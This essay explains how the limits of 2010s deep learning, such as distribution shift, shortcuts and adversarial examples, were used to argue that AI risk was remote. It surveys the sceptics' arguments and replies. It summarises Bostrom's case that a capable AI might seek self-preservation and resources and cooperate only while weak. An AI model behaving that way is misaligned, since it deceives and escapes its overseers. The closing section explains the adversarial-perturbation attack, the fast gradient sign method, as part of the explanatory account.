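# Brittleness and Narrowness of 2010s Deep Learning as Grounds for Dismissing General AI Risk

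## What could deep learning do in the 2010s, and what made it narrow and brittle?

Deep learning is a way of building artificial intelligence (AI) systems by training neural networks with many layers. An algorithm adjusts a network's numerical weights to reduce the errors the network makes on a body of data. From 2012 deep learning was the leading technique in AI, and it brought large gains in recognising images and speech, translating text and playing games. But each system did one job, or a few closely related ones, and its performance could fall sharply when its inputs changed in ways a person would hardly notice.

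These weaknesses became part of a debate about AI risk after 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom and several famous technologists warned that AI might one day surpass human intelligence and escape human control. Many machine learning researchers replied that existing networks broke so easily and understood so little that dangerous general AI was too far off to need attention yet. This argument, called "the dismissal" here, depends on technical facts about how networks learn and how researchers test them.

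### How a network learns

The task in CIFAR-10, one of the most popular datasets of the 2010s, is to sort small colour photographs into ten classes: airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. Each picture measures 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the classifier receives 3,072 numbers. It returns a score for each class, and its answer is the class with the highest score.

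Layers of simple units connect the pixels to the scores. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum z through a fixed function. In the 2010s this was usually max(0, z), which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result goes to units in the next layer. In a review for *Nature*, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), three pioneers of deep learning, compared the weights to knobs and wrote that a typical system might have hundreds of millions of them.

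At first the knobs have random settings and the scores are worthless. The training algorithm shows the network a small batch of pictures that people have already labelled, and computes a single number, the error L, from the gap between the actual scores and the desired ones. For every weight w it also computes a gradient, ∂L/∂w, which is the rate at which the error would grow if that weight grew a little. Then it moves every weight a short way in the opposite direction:

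w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small step size. If a photograph of a cat received a high score for "dog", the step weakens the connections that raised the "dog" score and strengthens those that raise the "cat" score. Backpropagation computes the gradients by applying the chain rule, starting from the error at the output and working back through the layers. The algorithm repeats the step over many batches until the average error stops falling. This is called gradient descent, or stochastic gradient descent when, as here, each step uses only a small sample of the data.

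The network learns what a cat looks like from labeled pictures, without an engineer describing one. Units in the first layer typically come to respond to edges, those in the second to arrangements of edges, and those in later layers to parts of familiar objects. LeCun and colleagues expected many more successes because the method needed so little engineering by hand. But this also meant that any rule would do if it gave the right labels on the training pictures, even a rule that had little to do with cats.

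Supervised learning, the most common form of deep learning during the decade, trains a system on examples with known answers. In reinforcement learning, the system receives rewards for its actions, such as points in a video game, rather than correct answers. Training adjusts the weights so that actions that led to high rewards become more likely.

### Why researchers test on data from the same source

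Low error on the training pictures proves very little about how a classifier will do on new ones. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the extreme case of a program that memorises every training example. It could score perfectly on those examples by looking up their labels, but it would have to guess on any other picture. Researchers therefore hold back some labelled data for testing. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, and a classifier's quoted accuracy is its score on the test images.

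Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this division of the data machine learning's "one simple trick". Competition on shared test sets became what Hardt calls the field's "iron rule", a phrase that *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) adopts. Researchers justified a new method largely by showing that it beat the best previous score.

Measuring a classifier's error on test pictures has a sound statistical basis. Suppose a source, or distribution, D produces pictures x with correct labels y. The true error of a classifier f is the probability that f(x) ≠ y for a new picture from D. Nobody can observe this probability directly, but the share of mistakes on n test pictures estimates it with a standard deviation of at most √(0.25/n). For 10,000 pictures, that is at most 0.005, so a researcher can be about 95% confident that the measured error is within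 one percentage point of the true error. This assumes that the test pictures are independent draws from D and that nobody used them to choose the classifier.

By the late 2010s, researchers had been choosing classifiers by their CIFAR-10 test scores for years. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) built a new test set, as similar to the original as they could make it, to check whether that practice had made the scores misleading. They drew images from the same source as the original, Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures filed under search keywords. They matched the mix of keywords within each class (the most common for "airplane" was "stealth bomber"), followed the original labelling instructions and removed near-duplicates. They ran no classifier on the roughly 2,000 new images until the set was complete.

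All of the 30 or so classifiers they tried did worse. Widely used networks fell from about 93% accuracy to about 85%, a loss equal to several years of progress on the dataset, and the best one fell from 97% to 93%. The ranking hardly changed, however. A straight line fitted the results well:

new accuracy ≈ 1.62 × old accuracy − 65.5

with accuracies in percent. Had researchers merely tuned their networks to the old test pictures, recent gains should have shrunk or vanished on the new ones. Instead each point gained on the old set went with about 1.6 points on the new. Recht and colleagues concluded that the likelier culprit was some minute difference between the two sets of pictures, and they called the field's accuracy figures "brittle". *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports drops of 11% to 14% in a similar exercise on ImageNet, a much larger image collection,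 again with better classifiers losing less. The two experiments supported the sceptics on how fragile the networks were, though they gave no sign that progress had stalled.

### What distribution shift does to the guarantee

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it is used on. The one-point margin above applies only to the source D. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* illustrates the problem with cats and dogs. If the world could change arbitrarily, the pictures might stay the same while all the labels swapped, and no training data could have prepared a classifier for that. Some assumption about how the new data resemble the old is therefore necessary. When a classifier trained only on photographs is given cartoons, the assumption that a cat is still a cat holds, but the network may have learned to recognize cats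 by textures that cartoons lack.

The textbook's writers met a costlier case in practice, involving a start-up that was developing a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the company asked university students to donate. The writers told the company that a classifier could have separated the patients from the students almost perfectly, because the groups differed in age, hormone levels, diet and much else besides the disease. Testing on a held-back tenth of the samples would not have exposed the problem, since those samples would have had the same flaw.

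A much smaller experiment makes the mechanism easier to see. In *Deep Learning*, Marcus (2018), a psychologist at New York University and a persistent critic of the method, recalls training simple networks in 1997 to copy binary numbers from input to output. He trained them only on even numbers. The networks then copied some even numbers they had never seen, but failed on every odd one, turning 15 (1111 in binary), for instance, into 14 (1110). Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so ending the output in 0 was always correct during training. A person would have inferred the rule "copy the input", but the training data fitted the networks' rule equally well.

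### Brittle, narrow, general

Brittleness is a sharp loss of performance when inputs differ from the training data in ways that a person would barely notice or easily handle. Writers of the period did not all use the word this way. For learning systems, *A Boxology of Design Patterns for Hybrid Learning and Reasoning Systems* (2019) uses it only for weakness against deliberate attacks. The paper also applies it to older AI programs built from hand-written logical rules, which coped badly with exceptions and noisy data. Marcus notes that the Lighthill report of 1973, a critical assessment of AI that preceded a collapse of the field in that decade, had already found AI too brittle and too narrow for practical use.

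Narrowness is different from brittleness. Narrow AI performs one task or a small family of tasks. The CIFAR-10 classifier, for example, has ten outputs, so given a picture of a giraffe it can only distribute its scores among airplanes, frogs and the other eight categories, and it cannot translate a sentence. General AI, often called artificial general intelligence or AGI, would be able to learn and do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that humans can; Marcus associates it with "human-like flexibility in solving unfamiliar problems". Superintelligence would be far better than humans in nearly every intellectual domain. These terms describe how much a system can do and how well, but do not specify how reliable it is. A pocket calculator is extremely narrow and hardly brittle, and a system with very broad abilities might still fail on odd inputs.

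### The decade in outline

The boom began in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a network with 60 million weights in the ImageNet contest, which required programs to sort photographs into about a thousand categories. The network had trained on roughly a million images, and it nearly halved the previous error rate. That year the major speech-recognition groups were also developing deep networks, and Android phones were already running them. Google moved its public translation service to neural networks in 2016. DeepMind, a London company that Google owned, used reinforcement learning to match or beat people at many Atari video games in 2015 and to defeat Lee Sedol, a leading Go professional, in 2016. The approach began to change in 2018 with OpenAI's GPT and Google's BERT, which learned from large quantities of ordinary text by predicting missing or upcoming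 words and could then be adapted to many language tasks. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 with 175 billion weights, could attempt new tasks from a written instruction and a few examples.

### Bostrom's claim and the replies

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, before most of this had happened. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of the book, summarizes its argument. Bostrom argued that human-level machine intelligence has a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by the middle of the century, and that superintelligence might follow fairly soon afterwards. He also argued that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a very capable system need not share its makers' goals, and that many different final goals would give a system reason to preserve itself and acquire resources. He concluded that a superintelligence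 is likely to be catastrophic for humanity unless its designers take great care over its goals.

In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the book, Bostrom also argued that a good record with weaker systems might mislead people. "When dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous," he wrote. Cars and robots have fewer accidents as they become smarter, so people infer that smarter AI is safer. But a system that can plan might cooperate only while it is too weak to do otherwise.

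Elon Musk, Bill Gates and the physicist Stephen Hawking voiced similar fears in public, and their fame helps to explain why specialists felt obliged to answer. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) remarked that none of the three was an AI researcher and turned to people who were. Brundage noted many opinion pieces that tried to debunk the worry by describing the limitations of current technology. Brundage thought these missed the point of Bostrom's book, that making advanced AI safe could be hard enough to justify starting decades early. In MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell pointed out that Bostrom had expressly declined to claim that the field was "on the threshold of a big breakthrough".

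The contrast that had provoked the specialists was still there in 2019, when Axios' *A reality check for AI hubris* set five years of warnings about superintelligence beside a field still arguing over how to give machines basic understanding. The sceptics' evidence came down to six limits:

- Adversarial fragility: an input altered slightly and on purpose could make a network fail. Researchers lightly defaced stop signs, and networks classified them as speed limit signs.
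- Shortcuts, which are decision rules that work on the usual test data but fail where the intended rule would succeed. One company trained a roadside detector partly on images from a game engine, in which every roadside had the same simple texture. The detector learned the texture and was useless in a real car.
- Missing common sense. People know without any training that a polyester shirt will not make a salad, and in 2018 Marcus knew of nobody who had even tried to answer such questions with deep learning.
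- Weak composition, or trouble in combining familiar parts in new ways. Someone who hears the invented verb in "John pilked a football to Mary" can go on at once to "John pilked Mary the football".
- No causal reasoning. A network can easily learn that taller children know more words, but it has no built-in means of representing that growing up accounts for both.
- Narrowness together with slow learning. Networks did best with thousands, millions or even billions of examples of a single task, whereas a person who hears that a "schmister" is a sister over 10 and under 21 can use the word straight away.

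## How did these limits become an argument that AI risk was remote?

A network that takes a stop sign for a speed limit sign is a faulty product. It takes several more steps to conclude from such faults that nobody need worry about superintelligence, and the people who drew that conclusion rarely wrote all the steps down. Pieced together from their articles and interviews, the dismissal runs as follows:

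1. Current AI systems have some limit L, such as brittleness, narrowness or a lack of common sense.
2. AI could threaten humanity only if it no longer had L.
3. Getting rid of L will take many decades, or breakthroughs that nobody yet knows how to make.
4. So it is too early to pay attention to the danger.

Step 1 was the least controversial because experiments supported it. Step 2 is easier to doubt than it looks. Chess programs beat every human player without anything like general intelligence. A reader commenting on *Q&A with Michael Littman on risks from AI*, an online interview with a machine learning researcher, argued that destruction might not require general intelligence either, since a machine that was merely very good at physics and engineering could be dangerous enough.

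Step 4 does not follow from steps 1 to 3 without a further assumption. Suppose dangerous AI will arrive in T years and learning to make it safe will take S years. The work then has to begin within T − S years. If T is 50 and S is 20, people can wait 30 years. If S is also 50, they have to start now. A large T is therefore reassuring only to someone who has some idea of S, and the sceptics offered many estimates of T but rarely one of S.

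Sceptics used the limits of deep learning to dismiss AI risk in three ways. The timing argument was that general AI was so far off that it hardly mattered how long safety work would take. The method argument was that deep learning was the wrong kind of technique, so its successes did not bring general AI much closer. The futility argument was that no one could do useful safety work until breakthroughs showed what general AI would be like. Many sceptics moved between these arguments, sometimes within one interview.

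### Decades or centuries away

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, argued in one article after another that AI risk was a long way off. In a reply to Musk and Hawking, excerpted by the University of Washington's computer science department (UW CSE, *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence*, 2014), he said that programs could not yet read an elementary school textbook or pass a fourth-grade science test. Two years later he granted that deep learning could recognise faces, translate and beat the best Go players, but insisted that it was "far from magic" (UW CSE, *Oren Etzioni in Wired*, 2016).

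To measure how far AI still had to go, Etzioni's institute offered $50,000 for a program that could take a standard eighth-grade science test. More than 780 teams worked on the problem for several months, and none scored above 60% even on the multiple-choice questions, he said in *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, an October 2016 interview in Scientific American. The best programs mostly looked for words that tend to occur together. Asked whether a plastic spoon, a wooden fork or an iron bat conducts electricity best, a program could choose the bat because "iron" appears near "electricity" more often than "plastic" appears near "conductivity".

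Etzioni called the systems of the day "narrow savants". AlphaGo, the program that beat Lee Sedol, had learned from 30 million positions, while a student preparing for an exam cannot study 30 million old exams. No program could read a chapter of a book and answer questions about it, as a ten-year-old can. He concluded that the existential risks were "decades away if not centuries away". But he thought that AI could "absolutely" spell doom on a thousand-year horizon, and he told the news site Inverse that it was reasonable to think about malevolent AI when looking 50 or 100 years ahead.

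A score of 60% shows how far programs had got by 2016, but says nothing about how fast they were moving. For dates Etzioni turned to his colleagues. He asked the Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a group of distinguished researchers, when they expected superintelligence. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 of them answered, a response rate of 41%:

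| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni treated 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", so he counted experts who expected a long wait as unworried and reported that few saw AI as a threat to humanity. Yet Russell, among the best-known people warning of the danger, was one of the Fellows who had answered "more than 25 years", and Bostrom thought the experts in his own surveys gave too little probability to late dates. Dafoe and Russell objected in MIT Technology Review that Etzioni had not asked anyone about threats. Bostrom had asked the hundred most cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad".

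It is also somewhat unclear what kind of AI the Fellows were predicting. Dafoe and Russell wrote that the question concerned superintelligence, but Etzioni told Scientific American that he had asked about a computer "as smart as people are in the broad sense". If Dafoe and Russell were right, the Fellows may have expected human-level AI much earlier than the dates they gave.

Their main reply addressed step 4. They suggested that most experts also expected some of the worst effects of climate change to be more than 25 years off, and that nobody took this as a reason to ignore those effects. They also challenged the confidence behind step 3 by citing Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist alive at the time, who dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine" on September 11, 1933. Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction.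 The example shows that the absence of a known route to a technology is weak evidence of a long wait, though one case can't show how often experts make this mistake.

Etzioni answered in November 2016. He apologised for having quoted an anonymous Fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, defended his survey as the kind of data the debate needed, and left the remaining differences for time to settle. (In 2020, as *New article from Oren Etzioni* relates, he listed warning signs by which people could tell that general AI was near.)

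Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had directed MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, put the date much later. In Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), he called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years", and thought that with spectacular luck AI might have "the intentionality of a lizard" within 30 years. In the same article, he cited a study of 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950, in which experts had done no better than laypeople and the most common answer was always 15 to 25 years ahead. He concluded that no one knows and people just guess, which is as much a reason to distrust his own "few hundred years" as to distrust a promise of general AI by 2040.

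### The wrong kind of method

Brooks's better argument, in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015), was that people were mistaking the performance of neural networks for competence. When a person captions a photograph "a baby with a stuffed toy", we rightly infer, from what we know of people, that they can also point to the baby, know roughly how babies are put together and could work out where to hold a bottle. By 2014 networks could produce the same caption, and Brooks argued that people were wrongly making the same inference about them. The network could locate the baby in the picture only vaguely and probabilistically, and it might well have labelled a grotesque collage of eyes and feet "baby". Brooks compared going from such captions to fears of runaway AI with seeing a more efficient car engine and expecting warp drive.

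Brooks (2017) complained that whenever he doubted that general AI would be dangerous, people told him he did not understand how powerful it would be. He argued that since nobody knew how to build such a system, nobody knew its limits, and its defenders could credit it with any power they liked. He noted that no program in 2017 could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. He did believe that general AI was possible in principle. He kept to the distinction between performance and competence after chatbots had become popular, and Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports him denying that AI was on the verge of replacing programmers, drivers or scientists.

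The distinction is sound. A network that captions pictures like a person need not be close to a person in other ways, though how far away it is remains unknown. Brooks acknowledged this uncertainty in 2015, noting that captioning had improved far more in five years than specialists would have predicted. He also wrote that the many researchers who had once been sure backpropagation had no future "were wrong."

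Devdatt Dubhashi and Shalom Lappin, two professors in Sweden, set out the method version most systematically. In *AI Dangers*, a column for *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the main professional society for computing, they called the jump from deep learning to superintelligence "more than fanciful" (Dubhashi and Lappin, 2017). They argued that almost all the recent advances relied on large sets of labelled examples, although most of the world's data has no labels, and that advances in specialised tasks such as image recognition did not extend to general learning that needs complex reasoning. The algorithms also, they said, did not rewrite themselves in a loop of self-improvement, which is how superintelligence arises in the classic scenario. Finally, in their account, AI had not improved exponentially as computer chips had, but moved in "irregular, and often unanticipated spurts".

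Dubhashi and Lappin judged the probability of superintelligent machines taking off in this way "exceedingly small, at least within the foreseeable future", and attributed the same view to most leading researchers. They thought Bostrom's case rested largely on "mere logical possibility". They contrasted AI with climate change and gene editing, where scientists understand the mechanism well enough to estimate the danger and plan a response. They wanted governments to focus on job losses instead.

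The column described the systems of 2017 accurately, but its inferences were flawed. If progress comes in spurts that nobody anticipates, a specialist cannot be confident that the next one is far off. It is also hard to maintain both that the science is too immature for a credible estimate of the risk and that the risk is exceedingly small.

Some leaders of deep learning described its limits in much the same terms. Yoshua Bengio told Knight (2016), in *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, that people were "grossly overestimating" the progress so far. He said that machines learned slowly, by extracting information from millions of examples, and improved themselves only "in very specialized ways". For self-driving cars, people had to label which parts of an image were road and which were pedestrians, whereas children and animals learn to see without such labels. "We're missing something big," Bengio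 said. But when Knight asked whether it was still important to think now about the eventual consequences of AI, he replied "Absolutely". He worried more about misuse and unemployment than about a takeover by machines. He accepted most of steps 1 to 3, but he did not treat the whole subject as premature.

### Marcus's ten concerns

The fullest inventory of limits came from Marcus in 2018. He listed ten concerns about deep learning as it then stood:

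1. It needs huge amounts of data and cannot learn a concept from a definition.
2. What it learns is shallow and transfers badly. A program trained on the Atari game Breakout failed when researchers changed the height of the paddle.
3. It has no natural way to represent hierarchy, such as a clause inside another clause.
4. It struggles with open-ended inference, for instance about who is leaving in "John promised Mary to leave" and "John promised to leave Mary".
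5. Its workings are opaque, which matters to a doctor or a trader who wants to know the reason for a decision.
6. It makes little use of existing knowledge. Researchers trained a network to predict how towers of blocks fall without giving it Newton's laws.
7. It cannot inherently tell causation from correlation.
8. It presumes a stable world. Marcus feared that it would go the way of Google Flu Trends, which forecast flu from web searches and missed the peak of the 2013 season.
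9. Its answers are often good but not trustworthy. Networks have mistaken patterns of yellow and black stripes for school buses.
10. It is hard to engineer with. An aircraft designer can combine parts that come with guarantees, and machine learning offers no comparable guarantees.

Marcus regarded many of the ten limits as extensions of one problem, the failure of networks to generalise beyond the region their training examples cover, which he had found in 1997 with his even and odd numbers. If he was right, a single advance might remove several limits together, and the list was a weaker reason to expect a long wait than ten obstacles that each needed a separate breakthrough. He also wrote that if researchers could build systems that set their own goals and reasoned abstractly, as children do when they decide to build a tower of bricks, "major progress might quickly follow". So even deep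 learning's best-known critic could think it was the wrong method without being committed to a distant date.

Marcus said very little about catastrophic risk. He remarked in a parenthesis, without argument, that apocalyptic fears seemed "for now" to be the stuff of science fiction. His main fear was that the field would get stuck on deep learning and neglect better ideas. He also feared that inflated promises would lead to disappointment and a collapse of funding. As an example of such a promise, he cited Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, who had written that AI could probably soon automate any mental task that takes a person less than a second. Marcus proposed combining neural networks with older methods based on logic and symbols, in the hope of reaching general AI.

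People who dismiss the risk often cite other critics alongside him, though their criticisms concerned only the method. François Chollet, the Google engineer who created a widely used deep learning library, said in December 2017 that vision and speech had entered "diminishing returns territory". Geoffrey Hinton, one of the method's inventors, said the same year that he was "deeply suspicious" of backpropagation because it depended on labelled data. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causation, complained that deep learning only fits curves. None of these remarks includes an estimate of when AI might become dangerous, so anyone who uses them as evidence that the risk is remote has to supply steps 2 and 3 separately.

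### Nothing useful to do yet

Ng made the debate's most famous comparison in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, an interview from early 2015. He said that he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. People might colonise Mars in a few hundred years, and crowding and pollution might then become urgent, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now." He said AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but that was so far away that "I don't know how to productively work on that."

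He supported the distant dates by pointing to translation systems. They had been trained on almost all existing parallel Chinese and English texts, far more than a person could read in a lifetime, and still translated much worse than people. He concluded that human learning must work very differently, and that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas". The original remark therefore drew on all three versions of the dismissal.

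Ng's remark became shorter with repetition. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that he said at a conference in March 2016 that "worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars". He used nearly the same words at Stanford, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017). This version mocks the worry and leaves out the question of whether anybody could do useful work on the problem.

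In Motherboard's *It's Way Too Early to Be Afraid of a Superintelligent AI* (2015), a graduate researcher in AI used the brittleness of existing systems to argue that preparing for general AI was futile. The researcher had just spent a week failing to stop a language system from breaking down on sentences containing the word "and", and reported that nearly all modern AI was "equally brittle". If one assumption changed, a system's makers were almost back where they started. The essay also relied on the claim that hardly anyone was trying to build general AI, apart from a fringe whose work seldom impressed. Since nobody knew what general AI would look like, the essay argued, it was "both unnecessary and virtually impossible to prepare for". Within a few years the claim that hardly anyone was trying was out of date, since DeepMind and OpenAI, which both openly aimed to build general intelligence,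 were among the most prominent laboratories in the field.

Michael Littman, a professor at Brown University who works on reinforcement learning, made a more careful argument for futility. He told Kaufman, in *Conversation with Michael Littman*, that machines would probably match human intelligence one day, but that many breakthroughs were needed first. He had found deep learning more brittle than he expected. When he tried to reproduce published results, they often depended on having a whole set of technical settings in just the right range, which is a different problem from the failures on altered images.

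Littman thought that because general AI was many breakthroughs away, nobody could productively work on reducing its risks yet. In his view, people who tried were reaching conclusions that were consistent with one another but that they couldn't test against the world. He reasoned that if nobody can tell whether work is making progress, it probably isn't. Kaufman asked what he would recommend if existing techniques were enough for general AI and only needed more engineering. Littman could hardly answer, because the supposition was so far from his beliefs. His argument that the work was futile therefore depended on step 3.

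The sceptics disagreed about what counted as useful work. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in 2016 by Dario Amodei and colleagues, listed research problems that one could study in existing machine learning systems. Littman, who had skimmed it, thought that getting better at specifying what we want from machines was valuable research with present uses, and he worked on it himself. But he denied that it would help with general AI, because nobody knew what general AI would be like. Dubhashi and Lappin praised the same paper for opening a discussion of practical ways to build safe and reliable systems.

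Dafoe and Russell pointed out in MIT Technology Review that the mathematician Norbert Wiener had clearly stated the central problem in 1960: a machine that is cleverer than people at pursuing the objective they gave it may do irreversible harm if they chose that objective badly. Nobody had solved the problem more than half a century later, which Dafoe and Russell saw as a reason to begin early because it suggested that S is large. Littman could have taken the same history as a sign that such work makes no progress when it starts too early. The disagreement is about whether research on present systems applies to later ones, and the brittleness of present systems does not settle that question.

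Even if early work is futile, that may not be reassuring, because people could then start only after the breakthroughs, and in some scenarios the danger follows soon after. Littman had an answer to this in the earlier *Q&A with Michael Littman on risks from AI*, where he gave only a 1% chance that a human-level AI with a very fast internet connection would lead to superhuman intelligence within five years, and put the chance of massive superhuman intelligence in that time at essentially zero. He argued that intelligence grows through experiments on the world, and that thinking harder about oneself cannot replace them. But he also expected the last five years before human-level AI to be "pretty boring", with only minor milestones, which makes it hard to say how researchers would know when to start.

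Littman's dates also make it harder to argue both that safety work is futile and that human-level AI is a long way off. He put the chance of roughly human-level AI at 50% by 2062 and 90% by 2112. A safety programme that needed 40 years would have had to begin in 2022 to be ready by 2062.

### Reassurances that did not depend on the limits

Some of the same people also gave reasons that did not depend on these limits. Etzioni argued in 2014 that the popular fear "equates intelligence with autonomy". A calculator does not start doing sums of its own, and in his view a more intelligent program would not start pursuing its own purposes either. Littman's January 2015 article, *'Rise of the Machines' is Not a Likely Future*, relied on the theory of computation. He argued that most problems we associate with human intelligence belong to a class with no known fast general method, so faster computers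 would not lead to an intelligence explosion. People handle such problems with rough mental models, he wrote, and machines would have to accept the same loss of accuracy.

Brooks rejected the best-known thought experiment about misaligned goals, in which a machine told to make paper clips turns everything within reach into paper clips. He replied that a program clever enough to outwit human society would understand the trouble it was causing. That may be true, but Bostrom's argument does not require the machine to be ignorant, because a machine could understand that people object and still have no goal that gives their objections any weight. Dafoe and Russell made a related point about autonomy. The danger they described comes from a powerful system carrying out badly chosen objectives and does not require a "spontaneous malevolent consciousness".

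Brooks and Littman both thought it hopeless to prove mathematically that an AI system would be safe. Brooks observed that large teams could not prove even a 1,000-line program secure against hackers, and that people had lived with horses for thousands of years without proving any theorems about them. This counts against only the safety research that seeks such proofs.

### Why experts read the same limits differently

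In 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer, a researcher at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, published a study of the disagreement over step 3. In 2019 and early 2020 she had interviewed 25 experts, most of them in machine learning and computer science and the rest in fields such as philosophy, cognitive psychology and neuroscience. She asked what might prevent deep learning from leading to machines that match an average adult on tests of the mental abilities needed for economically useful work. Their answers included 40 limitations, many of them overlapping.

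The interviewees all considered deep learning useful and acknowledged its limits, but they disagreed about what would overcome those limits. Optimists thought it plausible that researchers already had all the fundamental ideas, and that skills such as reasoning and planning might emerge from larger networks with more data and computing power. Pessimists thought that essential insights were missing and that scaling up would be infeasible or hopelessly inefficient. They often cited what is known about human and animal minds, and they suspected that deep learning had already solved the easier problems.

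Cremer traced the dispute to five open scientific questions:

- Abstraction: do networks form abstract concepts effectively?
- Generalisation: is their success on new test data a reason for optimism?
- Causal models: does intelligence require compact explanations of how the world works, and can deep learning produce them?
- Planning: will long-term planning emerge if the training environment is complex enough?
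- Intervention: does a system have to learn by acting in a complex, real environment, and can deep learning support this?

On each question the two camps interpreted much the same evidence in opposite ways. One optimist said that a colleague who gave general AI a 0.1% chance within ten years was claiming far too much certainty about how intelligence works. Cremer had chosen her experts for the variety of their arguments, so her study does not establish how many researchers held either view. In a 2016 survey, the combined answers of 352 machine learning researchers gave a 50% chance that within 45 years machines would outperform people at every task, but individual forecasts ranged from near certainty within a decade to a 10% chance by the end of the century.

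Cremer drew a different lesson from the limits than the sceptics did. She wanted to know how serious the limits were because this affects how much time there is to prepare. She proposed that pessimists name tasks that would change their minds if solved, and that optimists try to solve them with deep learning. Her interviews ended shortly before OpenAI released GPT-3, an early large-scale test of the optimists' view.

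## Why do tiny changes to an image fool a network, and has that been fixed?

Adversarial fragility gave the sceptics their most memorable examples, and it is also the easiest of the six limits to define exactly. Let f be a classifier and x a picture that it correctly labels y. An adversarial example is an altered picture x + δ for which

f(x + δ) ≠ y, while |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

The number ε, called the attacker's budget, is the most that an attacker may change any colour value in the image. Computers store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers rescale these values to lie between 0 and 1. The usual budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, so an attacker may raise or lower each of an image's 3,072 values by at most eight steps on the original scale. A person will usually see the same cat in the altered picture.

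### The discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a network which recognises a photograph can fail to recognise an almost identical one. Until then it had seemed safe to assume otherwise. They took a picture and a wrong label, and had a computer search for the smallest change to the picture that would make the network assign that label. Finding the exact smallest change is out of reach for a deep network, but an approximate search succeeded on every picture they tried, with every network they studied. They got AlexNet, which had won the ImageNet contest in 2012, to label a random selection of photographs "ostrich", with an average distortion of about 0.0065, which is less than two steps on a 255-step pixel scale.

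Random changes to an image have to be much larger than adversarial ones to fool a network. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to a standard set of handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, and the classifier still got about half of them right. Adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero. The direction of a change therefore matters more than its size. The directions that fool the network are so rare that random sampling almost never finds one, which helps to explain why ordinary testing had not revealed them.

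The altered pictures also fooled networks other than the one they were made for. Among the digit classifiers with hidden layers, between 2% and 20% of the pictures made for one network fooled another, while fewer than 1% of pictures with stronger random noise fooled a network. Some pictures made for a network trained on one half of the data even fooled networks trained on the other half. If each network's faults were just random results of its own training, different networks should not have shared them.

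### Many small nudges

Google researchers proposed the first influential explanation a year later. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, started from the simplest possible classifier, one that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

An attacker who wants to raise this score adds ε to every input with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every input with a negative one. Each change then pushes the score the same way. If m is the average size of the weights, the score rises by

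ε × m × n

For a CIFAR-10 picture, n is 3,072. If the weights average 0.05 in size and the budget is 8/255, the shift is (8/255) × 0.05 × 3,072, or about 4.8. Suppose a classifier of this type chooses between "cat" and "dog", converts its score into a probability in the standard way, and is 90% confident of "cat". Moving the score by 4.8 towards "dog" reduces the probability of "cat" to about 7%.

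Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight has a size of 0.05 and each input moves up or down by 8/255 at random, the typical shift is (8/255) × 0.05 × √3,072, or about 0.09. The adversarial shift is 55 times larger, although no pixel has changed more.

A deep network has no single list of weights from pixels to score. But backpropagation can compute how the error L would respond to a small change in each pixel, just as it does for each weight during training. The attacker leaves the weights alone and moves the pixels in whichever direction increases the error:

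x′ = x + ε · sign(∂L/∂x)

Goodfellow and colleagues called this the fast gradient sign method. It needs only one gradient computation per picture. By changing each input value by at most 0.1, it made a CIFAR-10 network misclassify 87% of the test pictures and give the wrong labels an average probability of about 97%.

They argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like the simple classifier above. Engineers prefer nearly linear parts, such as max(0, z), because networks made from them are easier to train. The argument also explained why the weakness is not specific to deep learning and affects simple linear classifiers too. One that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6% misclassified 99% of them under attack with a budget of 0.25.

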